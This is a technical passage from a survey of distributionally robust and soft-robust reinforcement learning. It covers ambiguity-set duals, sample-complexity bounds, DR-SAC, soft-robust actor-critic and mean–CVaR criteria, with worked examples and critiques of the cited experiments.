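With a KL ball, each inner minimisation in robust value iteration runs over infinitely many distributions, and the data come from only one of them, the nominal one. A duality result gets around both problems. With u(s′) again the value of landing in s′,

min over p in the ball of Σ p(s′) u(s′) = max over β ≥ 0 of { −β log Σ p̄(s′) exp(−u(s′)/β) − βσ }.

The sum on the right is an expectation under the nominal distribution, so we can estimate it by averaging exp(−u/β) over observed next states. We also search over a single number, β, instead of over distributions.

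In the earlier example with three next states, the values were 10, 6 and 1 and the nominal probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. For σ = 0.2, the best β is about 5.1, and the worst average is 4.18, down from the nominal average of 6.2. Multiplying each nominal probability by exp(−u/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the worst distribution, in which the probability of the bad state rises from 0.2 to 0.46. The best β is also the rate at which the worst average falls as the radius grows, so increasing the radius by 0.01 lowers the worst average by about 0.01 × 5.1, or 0.05.

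The right-hand side is a maximum over β, so an algorithm that finds β only roughly gets a value that is too low, which is the cautious direction, provided that it estimates the expectation accurately. Errors in the expectation can remove the protection entirely. When states are continuous measurements, the data rarely contain the same state and action twice, so each pair usually has only one observed next state. The average of exp(−u/β) over one observation is exp(−u/β), and the expression reduces to u − βσ. Its maximum is u, at β = 0, with no penalty for σ. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, trace this difficulty to the logarithm around the expectation, and solve it by learning a model that can generate many next states for the same state and action.

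The other divergences have duals too. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give two that cap the values at a number α and then search for the best α:

- For total variation, the worst average is the maximum of Σ p̄(s′) min(u(s′), α) − σ(α − u_min), where u_min is the lowest value of any state.
- For chi-square, it is the maximum of the nominal mean of min(u, α) minus √(σ × its nominal variance).

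In the three-state example with σ = 0.2, these give 4.4 and 4.8. The total-variation formula has no logarithm or square root around an expectation, so a single observation gives an unbiased estimate of it for a given α.

### What "with probability 1 − δ" means in the theorems

Theorists compare these methods by sample complexity, the amount of data a method needs to reach a given accuracy. In the standard setting, a simulator supplies N independent next states for every state and action. The method estimates the nominal model from the observed frequencies, puts a ball of radius σ around each estimated distribution and runs robust value iteration, which returns a policy π̂. Chen and colleagues present theorems that Shi and colleagues proved in 2023 (later version 2026). By these theorems, if N is large enough, the robust value of π̂ is within ε of the best robust value of any policy, from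 every starting state, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability in this statement refers to the draw of the training data, not to deployment. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of the datasets that the simulator could have produced, the learned policy is nearly optimal for the robust objective. The balls surround the true nominal model, the one inside the simulator, so σ does not have to cover the estimation error, which is included in ε instead.

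A bound on the return does follow. Let y* be the best robust value. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

ρ(π̂, P) ≥ y* − ε for every model P in the ball around the true nominal model.

If the deployment model lies inside the ball, the return is therefore at least y* − ε. The theorem does not establish how likely the model is to lie inside the ball. Suppose p is 0.96 in the simulator and σ is 0.05 in total variation. Then y* is 5.5, and with enough data the method chooses A. A returns 6.9 if p is 0.95 at the new site, but only 3.6 if p is 0.8, in which case B would have been better. Collecting enough data to lower δ from 5% to 0.1% does not make either case more likely.

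If the policy will run in exactly the environment that produced the data, the true model is at the centre of the ball and the bound applies. But it would also apply with σ = 0, and y* would be higher.

The number y* is also unknown, because it depends on the true nominal model. With a total-variation ball, the user can get a usable number by adding the estimation error to the radius. This works because total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL does not. Suppose A kept earning in 96% of 1,000 independent trials in the simulator. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed rate exceeds the true one by more than 0.039 with probability at most 5%. If it does not, then at every site within 0.05 of the simulator, p is at least 0.96 − 0.039 − 0.05 = 0.871, and A returns at least 4.6. This is a frequentist guarantee at 95% confidence for all such sites. To drop the requirement that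 the site be within 0.05 of the simulator, the user would need evidence about how much p varies between sites, such as measurements from earlier ones.

### How much data each ball requires

For rewards between 0 and 1, the table shows how the required number of samples grows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and σ = 0.2.

| Set | Samples for each state and action | Example |
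|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1,000 |
| Total variation | 1/((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, σ} ε²) | 500 |
| Chi-square, enough | (1 + max{√σ, σ}/(1 − γ)) / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 5,500 |
| Chi-square, at least | (1 + σ/(1 − γ)) / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 3,000 |

For total variation, Shi and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. For chi-square, the upper and lower bounds agree when σ is below about (1 − γ)² or above about 1. The grower's 300 transitions are far fewer than any of these numbers, and they are not independent draws from a simulator.

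With a total variation ball, robust learning can need less data than ordinary learning because the robust values of different states are closer together. Nature can always send a fraction σ of the probability to the worst state, whatever the policy does. The best values in an ordinary MDP with γ = 0.9 can differ by up to 10, but with σ = 0.2 the best robust values differ by at most 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6. Values in a narrower range take fewer samples to estimate, but needing fewer samples does not mean that the policy is better. As σ approaches 1, there is little to learn about transitions because nature can send the process to the worst state after any action.

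The chi-square ball has the opposite effect because it magnifies errors about rare events. If a failure has nominal probability f, nature can raise it by √(σ f(1 − f)). With σ = 1 and f = 0.0001, the worst-case probability is about 0.01. If the data contain no failures, the estimated f and the worst-case probability are both zero, so an error of 0.0001 in the nominal model becomes an error of about 0.01 in the worst case. With total variation, the shift is σ whatever f is.

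This seems to contradict Wang and Zou, whose chi-square set required less data than their L1 set. But their radius covered estimation error and shrank as data accumulated, while σ stays fixed here.

Lu and colleagues also cover KL and Wasserstein balls, but for the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted return. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best robust average from about SA·h²/(p_min² ε²) samples, where h measures how much the starting state matters under the robust optimum and p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. If the rarest transition has probability 0.01, the factor 1/p_min² is 10,000. The same rate holds for total variation and for a family of divergences that includes a multiple of chi-square.

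Some narrower results avoid p_min, according to the comparison by Lu and colleagues. For total variation, Yang and colleagues (2026) need about SA(h + σh²)/ε² samples. For KL and chi-square, the number of samples Roch and colleagues (2026) need grows slightly faster than 1/ε² and with the square of a quantity at least as large as h. Xu and colleagues (2025) cover total variation and Wasserstein balls, and the number of samples they need depends on how quickly the process forgets its starting state. All three make stronger assumptions about how the states connect.

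### DR-SAC: the KL dual with neural networks

The theorems above concern finite lists of states and actions. For robots and other systems with continuous states and actions, Cui and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method in which one neural network, the actor, chooses actions and others, the critics, estimate their value. SAC also pays the actor a bonus for randomness. The robust version, DR-SAC, learns from a fixed dataset in four repeated steps:

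1. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce random samples resembling its data, generates several possible next states for each recorded state and action.
2. Another network takes the state and action and outputs a value of β.
3. The KL dual, computed over the generated next states, replaces the ordinary average in the critics' training target.
4. The actor shifts towards actions that the critics now rate highly.

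The network for β makes training much faster. Training on a simulated pendulum took 260 minutes when β was solved for separately at each state and action, compared with 4.7 minutes for DR-SAC and 1.7 for plain SAC.

Cui and colleagues trained on a million recorded transitions for each of five simulated tasks, then changed the simulator and measured the average reward. They trained with several KL radii and kept the one that did best:

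| Task | Radii tried | Radius kept | Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5 | Length changed by 20% | 35% better than SAC |
| Cartpole | 0.25 to 1 | 0.75 | Noise in the observed state | Over 75% better than SAC at two noise levels |
| LunarLander | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 | Engine power changed by 20% | 240, all other methods below 180 |
| Reacher | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | Noise in the observed state | Best at every noise level |
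| HalfCheetah | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | Joint damping changed by up to 50% | Above 6,300, SAC falls below 5,950 |

In the paper, δ denotes the radius, so "δ = 0.5" is not a failure probability. Tuning the radius this way requires testing on perturbed versions of the system, and the chosen radius depends on which perturbations the designer thought of. If the final scores come from the same perturbations, they overstate the method's performance.

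The comparison with robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), an earlier robust method for continuous actions, is also flawed because Cui and colleagues gave RFQI's total-variation ball the same numerical radius as DR-SAC's KL ball. At the Cartpole radius of 0.75, a probability of 0.96 can fall to 0.56 in a KL ball and to 0.21 in a total-variation ball. RFQI therefore had to guard against much larger changes, which may explain part of its weaker performance.

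Cartpole is also the clearest test of whether robustness lowers performance in the unperturbed environment. All the methods reached the maximum score of 500 there, so DR-SAC did no worse than the others, although a capped score can hide differences in skill.

The worst-case bound does not apply to most of these tests. The pendulum simulator is deterministic, so a longer pendulum moves to a next state that has zero probability in the nominal model, and no KL ball around that model contains the longer pendulum. DR-SAC's ball only reweights the next states that its autoencoder generated. A Wasserstein ball could include a slightly longer pendulum, because the next state moves only a short distance. Cui and colleagues also tested random replacement of actions on Cartpole. This change fits in a total-variation ball, because if 10% of actions are random, each next-state distribution moves by at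 most 0.1. Noise in the observed state changes only what the policy sees and leaves the transition probabilities the same.

The critics' estimate can't serve as y either, because it includes the bonus for randomness and relies on a learned model of the dynamics. Cui and colleagues bound the effect of errors in that model, but the bound contains an exponential factor. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, and rewards of up to 1, this factor is at least e²⁰⁰.

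### Increasing the radius during training

A large radius can make the early stages of training so pessimistic that the agent learns little. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start with a small KL radius and raise it as the agent improves. They use β as the price of robustness. Over a whole run, the robust value falls at a rate of γβ̄/(1 − γ) as the radius grows, where β̄ is the average β over the states and actions that the policy visits in the worst model. After each round of training, the radius changes as follows:

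new σ = σ − λ [ γβ̄/(1 − γ) + 2α(σ − σ_target) ].

The first term in the brackets restrains the radius while the robustness penalty is large, and the second moves it towards the target. λ sets the step size, and α sets the strength of the second term. The two terms balance at σ = σ_target − γβ̄/(2α(1 − γ)), so training can settle at a smaller radius than the target. The convergence bound by Satheesh and colleagues includes a gap of this kind, which longer training does not remove.

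They set the target radius to 1 for every task, arguing that this covers a wide range of changes. With this radius, nature can lower a probability of 0.96 to 0.48, or make a next state certain if its nominal probability is at least 0.37.

Satheesh and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with three learning algorithms. At test time, they added noise to the observations, replaced 10% to 50% of actions with random ones, or rescaled the physical parameters at the start of each episode. The table gives average scores from the tests with rescaled parameters, for policies trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

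| Robot | Largest change in physics | Plain PPO | Fixed radius | Growing radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 |
| Hopper | 50% | 416 | 267 | 474 |
| Walker2d | 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
| Walker2d | 50% | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 386 | 478 | 935 |
| Humanoid | 10% | 133 | 132 | 216 |
| Humanoid | 50% | 127 | 128 | 215 |

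The 10% tests are closest to the training environment, so they best indicate how much nominal performance was lost. With the fixed radius, scores were about half lower than plain PPO's on Hopper and 71% lower on Walker2d. The fixed radius did worse than plain PPO on these two robots even with 50% changes, where robust training should help most. The growing radius had the highest score in every row, and Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% across their experiments. All these scores are averages over randomly drawn physics, so a policy can score well and still fail for some parameter values.

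Whether a fixed radius lowers the score also depends on the learning algorithm. With DDPG, another common method for continuous actions, the fixed-radius version scored 815 on Hopper in the 10% physics test, compared with 675 for the plain version. Each figure comes from only five training runs, and the uncertainty is large. For example, the 95% interval for the fixed-radius PPO score of 529 on Hopper extends 383 points either way.

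## Averaging over models: the first soft-robust methods

A ball around the nominal model gives full weight to every model inside it, however unlikely, and none to those outside. In *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018) replace the worst case with an average. They fix a probability distribution ω over the uncertainty set and look for the policy with the best average performance over models drawn from ω. This is Xu and Mannor's criterion with a single distribution in the ambiguity set.

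Derman and colleagues motivate their method with the choice between founding a company and teaching. A robust method selects teaching because the company might fail. They wanted a policy between that and the "aggressive" one, which assumes the nominal model is correct. The user controls the balance through ω, the weights on the models. Putting all the weight on the nominal model gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and moving weight to bad models makes the policy more cautious.

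### The soft-robust actor-critic

The algorithm, SR-AC, maximises the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted return. It has a critic, which keeps an estimate v(s) of how good each state is, and an actor, which adjusts the policy. Let P̄ be the mean model under ω. Each round has five steps:

1. Take an action a in the current state s of the nominal model and observe the reward r.
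2. Move a running average J of the rewards slightly towards r.
3. Compute the error e = r − J + Σ P̄(s, a, s′) v(s′) − v(s), summing over next states s′.
4. Adjust the critic to make the error smaller.
5. Make action a more likely in state s if e is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Only step 3 differs from an ordinary actor-critic, which uses v at the next state it observed. A robust actor-critic uses the lowest average of v under any model in the uncertainty set. Averaging over the models takes little more computation than ordinary learning, so the method scales to large problems.

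Derman and colleagues prove that SR-AC converges with probability 1 to a policy close to a local maximum of the average performance if the critic's approximation error is small enough. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other in every model, under any policy, and that the learning rates shrink at suitable speeds.

The proof does not quite match the algorithm. It assumes that J converges to the average reward in the mean model, but step 2 uses rewards from the nominal model. In the start-up experiment below, teaching earns 1,600 per episode in the nominal model and 736 in the mean model, so the difference can be large.

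### What "between aggressive and robust" meant in the experiments

The start-up experiment has three actions, all with the same unknown probability of success. The nominal probability is 0.8, and the uncertainty set contains 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. One choice of ω puts weight 0.47 on 0.1 and gives a mean success probability of 0.368. The last three columns show the resulting average payoffs.

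| Action | If it succeeds | If it fails | Nominal model (0.8) | Mean model (0.368) | Worst model (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 100,000 | −100,000 | 60,000 | −26,400 | −80,000 |
| Intermediate | 5,000 | −100 | 3,980 | 1,777 | 410 |
| Teaching | 2,000 | 0 | 1,600 | 736 | 200 |

During training on the nominal model, the aggressive agent earned the most, the robust agent the least, and the soft-robust agent an amount in between. When Derman and colleagues tested the agents with a lower probability of success, the aggressive agent fell below the other two. The robust agent's score stayed steady but was lower than the soft-robust agent's.

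The difference between the two agents in that last result must come from how the robust agent learned, not from its worst-case objective. The intermediate action yields more reward than teaching in every model of the set, including the worst one, so an agent that solved the max-min problem exactly would choose it too.

Averaging doesn't always produce a compromise either. If ω had a mean of 0.52, the start-up would return 4,000 on average and the intermediate action 2,552. The averaging rule would then choose the start-up, which loses 80,000 on average if the true probability is 0.1.

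The other two experiments used neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and can score up to 200. The uncertainty set contained five pole lengths drawn around a nominal length of 0.3. The soft-robust agent outperformed the robust agent near the nominal length and the non-robust agent on longer poles. With a different ω, it performed much like the robust agent.

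In Pendulum, where the agent swings a weight upright, the set contained ten masses around a nominal mass of 2. The soft-robust agent again scored between the others. Derman and colleagues ran 800 episodes for each mass, but scores varied so much that they reported the average of the best 200. That average leaves out the failures that a cautious policy should prevent.

"Between aggressive and robust" therefore describes score curves at different test settings, not a property that the method guarantees. The weights in these experiments were also drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so they were not based on evidence about which pole length or mass was likely.

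Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, tested a similar update on nine simulated control tasks, with three equally weighted models in each set. The soft-robust agent beat the non-robust one on every task except Cheetah, but it did not beat the robust agent. The tests probably favoured caution. In the pendulum task, for example, the agents trained on lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, but one set of tests used lengths of 1.5 to 1.7 metres. In the two tasks where they also tested the nominal environment, the robust agent lost little performance there, so a softer method had little to recover.

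Mankowitz and colleagues also compared the robust and soft-robust agents with domain randomisation, a common technique that trains one agent in several versions of the environment and averages its learning errors. Both agents did much better on two tasks. Mankowitz and colleagues credit adversarial training, but that can't explain the soft-robust agent's advantage, because its update contains no adversary. The soft-robust agent may have done better because it gathers its experience in the nominal environment and uses the other versions only to compute next states.

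### An average over models or one average model

SR-AC evaluates a policy in the mean model P̄ instead of in each model separately, on the grounds that performance in P̄ equals the average performance over models. Whether this is true depends on whether the uncertainty is dynamic, with a new model at every step, or static, with one model throughout.

Derman and colleagues justify the step by treating every visit to a state as a visit to a new state with its own draw of the model. The same approach, called dynamic uncertainty, reduced Xu and Mannor's problem to an ordinary robust one.

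With static uncertainty the step fails, even for a process that meets all the theorem's other assumptions. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works, and a broken machine is repaired with probability 0.1 at each step. A working machine survives each step with probability 0.9 in the good model and 0.1 in the bad one, and the two models are equally likely. In the long run it works half the time in the good model and a tenth of the time in the bad one, so it earns 0.3 per step when averaged over the two models. In the mean model, where the survival probability is 0.5, it earns about 0.17.

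For policies A and B, this changes the decision. In the even case, A returns 10 or 1 with equal probability:

| Even case | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return over models | 5.5 | 4 | A |
| Return in the mean model (p = 0.5) | 1.82 | 4 | B |

The gap arises because A depends on the same p at every step, as in the earlier example with partly known probabilities. The start-up experiment could not reveal this problem because each episode has only one uncertain step, so the average payoff is the same either way.

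Lobo and colleagues bounded the gap between the two calculations in 2020. If rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, the gap is at most γε₁/(1 − γ), where ε₁ is the largest L1 distance between any two models' discounted counts of visits to each state. If all models give the same counts, the gap is zero. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns can't differ by more than 10, so the bound is informative only if ε₁, which can be as large as 20, is below about 1.1. For policy A, ε₁ is 18 and the bound is 162, while the actual gap is 3.68.

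The same paper shows an advantage of averaging returns rather than models. If the true model is drawn from the prior, the policy with the highest posterior mean return has an average post-decision surprise of zero, because its estimated return is the correct average for every dataset. In simulations on small random MDPs, using the mean model reduced the overestimate only slightly compared with using the observed frequencies.

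Individual errors can be large even when the average surprise is zero. In the even case, A earns either 4.5 more or 4.5 less than its estimate of 5.5. It never earns 5.5 or 1.82, and a reader can't tell from either number that A earns 1 under half the models.

A mean return supports a useful guarantee only when it is close to the highest possible return. If a return never exceeds 10, and y is the highest level it reaches with probability at least q, its mean is at most 10q + y(1 − q). In the rare case, A's mean of 9.64 implies a return of at least 2.8 with probability at least 95%. In the even case, the same calculation gives −80, which is useless because A always earns at least 1.

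### Maximising the mean when the model stays fixed

Finding the policy with the highest mean return is intractable in general when the model stays fixed. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that, for runs of three or more steps, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that always achieves more than 7/8 of the best possible average reward across a set of MDPs.

Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, treat the mean model as the simplest approximation and improve on it for problems with a fixed number of steps. They use the fact that the state a process has reached is evidence about the model. If A is still earning after one step in the even case, p must be 1. An earlier method, WSU, keeps the original weights at every step, so it would still give half the weight to p = 0. Su and Petrik's method, CADP, corrects the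 weights:

1. Start with some policy.
2. Going forwards in time, compute for each step, state and model the probability that this model is the true one and the process is in this state.
3. Going backwards from the last step, choose in each state the action with the highest value, averaged over models with these probabilities as weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new policy until it stops improving.

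The mean return never falls from one round to the next, though the procedure may stop at a local maximum. Su and Petrik prove that CADP never does worse than WSU, and it did substantially better than existing methods on several benchmarks. CADP's policy depends only on the time and the current state, though a policy that used the whole history could in principle achieve a higher mean return.

### Learning the uncertainty set during training

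SR-AC keeps ω and the uncertainty set fixed. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) introduces URBE, an algorithm that updates the set while the agent acts. Unlike SR-AC, it optimises for the worst case. URBE puts an L1 ball around the posterior mean for each state and action and moves the centre as data arrive. It computes robust values for the actions and an upper bound on the posterior variance of those values. The agent adds random noise to the values, scaled by the square root of this bound, so it tries actions whose robust value is still uncertain.

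In a small test, a safe action gave a reward of 0.14, and risky actions gave a reward of 1 with a probability that changed during the run from 0.001 to 0.8, then to 0.1, then to 0.9. A robust agent with a fixed uncertainty set always took the safe action. URBE adapted and collected more reward than a similar exploring agent that ignored adversarial transitions.

DQN-URBE, the version for larger problems, keeps a fixed list of models instead of updating the set, and only adds the exploration noise. Derman and colleagues trained it to drive a simulated rover across a grid where each move towards the goal had a 0.005 probability of ending in failure. A robust agent whose set contained 15 failure probabilities between 0 and 1 avoided moving towards the goal, so it never reached it, even when the true probability was 0.005. DQN-URBE reached the goal and still coped when the probability rose to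 0.2. On Cart-Pole, DQN-URBE recovered after the pole length changed from 0.75 to 1.25 during training, while the robust agent never regained its best score.

This approach needs an agent that can experiment, and the grower, who has only a fixed log, can't. It also provides no confidence level, because URBE keeps the radius of the balls fixed instead of calculating it from δ.

### Penalising unlikely models

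"Soft robust" has another meaning, which comes from robust optimisation. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, let nature choose any model at every step but make it pay for deviating from the nominal one. If pₜ is the distribution nature chooses at step t and p̄ is the nominal distribution for the same state and action, the problem is

max over π of min over p₀, p₁, … of E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ D(pₜ, p̄) ) ].

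The penalty D adds to the agent's score, so nature deviates only where the damage exceeds the penalty. A penalty of zero inside a ball and infinity outside it recovers the ordinary robust problem. A gradual penalty is useful when it is unclear how large the ball should be.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a risk-sensitive one with no adversary, in which the agent discounts uncertain next states according to a convex risk measure. Every such measure corresponds to a penalty. If D is β times the KL divergence, the value of an uncertain next state is

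−β log Σ p̄(s′) exp(−v(s′)/β), summing over s′.

This is the dual of the KL ball with β fixed and the radius term removed, so there is no search over β. Zhang and colleagues use this simplification in an offline learning algorithm that needs no estimate of the transition model.

The risk in this equivalence is the chance of a bad next state within the nominal model, which remains even if that model is known exactly. Suppose the nominal p is 0.96. Policy A's return in this model is 7.35, but its penalised value is 4.57 with β = 2 and 3.35 with β = 1. The user would choose A with β = 2 and B with β = 1. Somebody has to choose β, as with the radius of a ball, and the right value changes if the rewards are in thousands of dollars instead of dollars.

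The penalised value is not a worst-case return either. With β = 2, nature lowers p to 0.71, where A returns only 2.77. The reported value of 4.57 is higher because it includes the penalties for lowering p, which are not part of the policy's return.

We must subtract these penalties to get a lower bound on the return. If the KL divergence of the true model from the nominal one is at most κ for every state and action, the return is at least the penalised value minus γβκ/(1 − γ). For A with β = 2 and κ = 0.05, this bound is 4.57 − 0.9 = 3.67, compared with 4.9 from the KL ball of the same radius. To turn either number into a guarantee on the return, we also need a probability that the true model lies within κ of the nominal one, which the penalised problem does not provide.

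## Weighing average return against the worst tail of models

A high mean return can hide models in which the policy does very badly, while a worst-case objective ignores how unlikely those models are. In their 2020 paper, Lobo and colleagues put both concerns into one score. They assume static uncertainty, with one unknown model throughout, and look for

max over π of { (1 − λ) · E[ρ(π, P)] + λ · CVaR_δ[ρ(π, P)] },

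where P follows the posterior. The user picks the tail fraction δ and a weight λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 only the mean counts, and with λ = 1 only the average over the worst δ fraction of models.

For policies A and B and δ = 0.05, the scores are:

| | Mean | CVaR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, even case | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 − 4.5λ |
| Policy A, rare case | 9.64 | 2.8 | 9.64 − 6.84λ |
| Policy B, both cases | 4 | 4 | 4 |

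A scores higher than B when λ is below 1/3 in the even case and below about 0.82 in the rare case. A robust method that allows p = 0, however, chooses B in both cases.

### The score as a worst case over reweighted models

Lobo and colleagues prove that the score is also a worst-case mean. Suppose sampled model i has posterior weight fᵢ. Nature may replace these weights with any others, ξᵢ, that add up to 1 and satisfy

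(1 − λ) fᵢ ≤ ξᵢ ≤ (1 − λ + λ/δ) fᵢ.

Nature must leave a share 1 − λ of the probability where it was, but can move the remaining share λ to the worst models, as long as no model's weight within that share grows by more than a factor of 1/δ. The score equals the lowest mean return nature can reach this way, because CVaR is the lowest mean obtainable under the same limit. In the even case with λ = 0.2, the weight on p = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and A's score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6.

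This is Xu and Mannor's distributionally robust criterion with a particular ambiguity set, except that here a single model is drawn and then stays fixed.

### Choosing λ

λ expresses a preference, so no statistical calculation can determine it. The ratio λ/(1 − λ) is the amount of mean return the user would give up for one more unit of CVaR. In the even case, switching from A to B lowers mean return by 1.5 and raises CVaR by 3, a loss of 0.5 per unit gained, so the switch is worthwhile once λ exceeds 1/3. In the rare case, the same switch lowers mean return by 5.64 and raises CVaR by only 1.2.

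Few people know in advance how much mean return they would give up for a higher CVaR. It is easier to solve the problem for several values of λ, list the mean and CVaR of each policy, and choose the policy with the highest mean among those whose CVaR is high enough. This method can miss a good policy, though. Suppose a third policy had a mean of 4.6 and a CVaR of 2.4 in the even case. No value of λ would give it the highest score, yet someone who needs a CVaR of at least 2 would prefer it to B.

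### Why the Bellman equation fails

Maximising the score is NP-hard because setting λ = 0 gives the problem of maximising the mean return when the model stays fixed, which is itself NP-hard. The Bellman equation fails even when λ = 0. Policy A has a mean return of 5.5 in the even case, but one reward plus the discounted mean value of the next state is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5.5, or about 3.48. This calculation values A at 5.5 if it is still earning after one step, but in that case p must be 1, so its value is 10.

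Another problem with CVaR is that it does not add up over independent parts. Suppose a project has two independent parts, each with a 4% chance of losing 1. With δ = 0.05, each part has a CVaR of −0.8, and these sum to −1.6. But the CVaR of the whole project is −1.03, because both losses rarely happen together.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) considers every criterion that depends only on the distribution of returns across models and never falls when returns rise. Under static uncertainty, only the worst case and the best case satisfy Bellman equations, even if the transition probabilities of different states are independent. If the model is redrawn at every step, the mean satisfies them too. VaR and CVaR do not satisfy them in either setting. This explains why robust MDPs have had so few tractable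 alternatives, despite years of interest in quantiles and tails.

The theorem does not rule out other algorithms, such as those that add information like a running risk level to the state. However, for CVaR within a single known model, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level, so a user who changes δ may have to solve the problem again.

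Another option is to change the criterion so that a Bellman equation holds. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR over the posterior at every Bellman step. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) also updates the posterior as data arrive, so the chosen action depends on the state and the current posterior. A CVaR taken step by step generally differs from the CVaR of the return, as the two-part project shows.

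### An exact program for small problems

For small problems, Lobo and colleagues write the static criterion as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable π(s, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. For each sampled model i, another variable, uᵢ(s, a), is the discounted number of times the policy takes a in s, multiplied by the model's weight. The constraint

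uᵢ(s, a) ≤ π(s, a) · fᵢ/(1 − γ)

forces uᵢ(s, a) to zero wherever the policy does not choose a, so the same policy applies in every model. The returns are linear in these variables, and the threshold formula for CVaR makes the tail term linear as well.

The pest problem has 255 integer variables and 25,500 continuous ones. Solving it gives the best stationary deterministic policy, but solving time can grow exponentially with problem size.

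A randomised policy may have a higher CVaR than any deterministic one. Suppose there are two equally likely models and two treatments, each of which returns 10 in a different model and 0 in the other. Either treatment alone has a CVaR of 0 at δ = 0.05. Choosing between them by a coin toss at the start gives an expected return of 5 in both models, so its CVaR is 5. A patient who gets the wrong treatment still gets a return of 0, because the guarantee covers only the expected return. Lobo and colleagues accept the restriction to deterministic policies partly because randomising treatment outside a medical trial may be unethical.

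### A rectangular approximation and its two errors

For larger problems, Lobo and colleagues approximate the criterion by a robust MDP, in two steps:

1. For each allowed reweighting, compute the return in the mean model instead of the mean of the returns.
2. Let nature choose the reweighting separately in each state, which makes the set of mean models s-rectangular.

Robust value iteration then applies. If nature may also choose separately for each action, each update only has to compute the mean and the CVaR of each action's next-step value over the samples and combine them with weights 1 − λ and λ. The algorithm, called soft-robust value iteration (SRVI), can also represent values as a weighted sum of features when there are too many states to list.

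The resulting policy's score falls short of the best possible by at most

(2γ ε₁ r_max + ε₂)/(1 − γ),

where r_max is the largest absolute reward. The first error, ε₁, comes from the average-model shortcut and measures how much the models disagree about which states the policy visits. The second, ε₂, comes from treating states independently. It vanishes if the models have the same order from best to worst in every state and for every action.

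In the pest problem, faster growth is probably bad at every pest level, so ε₂ may be small. But the growth rate also determines which levels occur, so ε₁ may be large. The bound is often too loose to use, as the earlier bound on the average-model shortcut was for policy A.

Even with λ = 1, the value that SRVI computes is not a guarantee on return at confidence 1 − δ. Suppose a project has ten stages and pays 1 if all of them succeed, without discounting. Each stage independently has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it certain to fail, and otherwise it always succeeds. With δ = 0.05, nature can raise the probability of a flaw from 1% to 20% in each stage, so the rectangular value is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. The project has at least one flaw with probability 9.6%, in which case it returns 0, so the probability of a return of at least 0.107 is only 90.4%, below the 95% that δ suggests.

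Lobo and colleagues write in an appendix that their approximate algorithm provides guarantees on the chosen quantile. The example shows that the guarantee holds only under further conditions. It is safer to compute the return of SRVI's policy in each sampled model and then calculate CVaR from those returns. For the project, this gives the correct CVaR, 0.

### Post-decision surprise

The static criterion also helps against the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the chosen option to earn less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this occurs even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

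The effect shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, instead of the 0.22 in the original paper.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse affects the estimate and not necessarily the decision. When the estimates are equally accurate, the option with the highest one may still be the best choice. In logged data, accuracy varies a great deal, and a rarely tried action can look best only because its estimate is noisy. Correcting the estimates can then change the decision too.

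As mentioned earlier, post-decision surprise (the true return minus the promised one) averages zero for the static criterion with λ = 0. Lobo and colleagues prove this in three steps:

1. Fix the data. The promised return is the posterior mean of the chosen policy's return.
2. Given the data, the true model follows the posterior, so the policy's true return has this same mean.
3. The average surprise is therefore zero for this dataset, whichever policy the data led us to choose. Averaging over datasets gives zero again.

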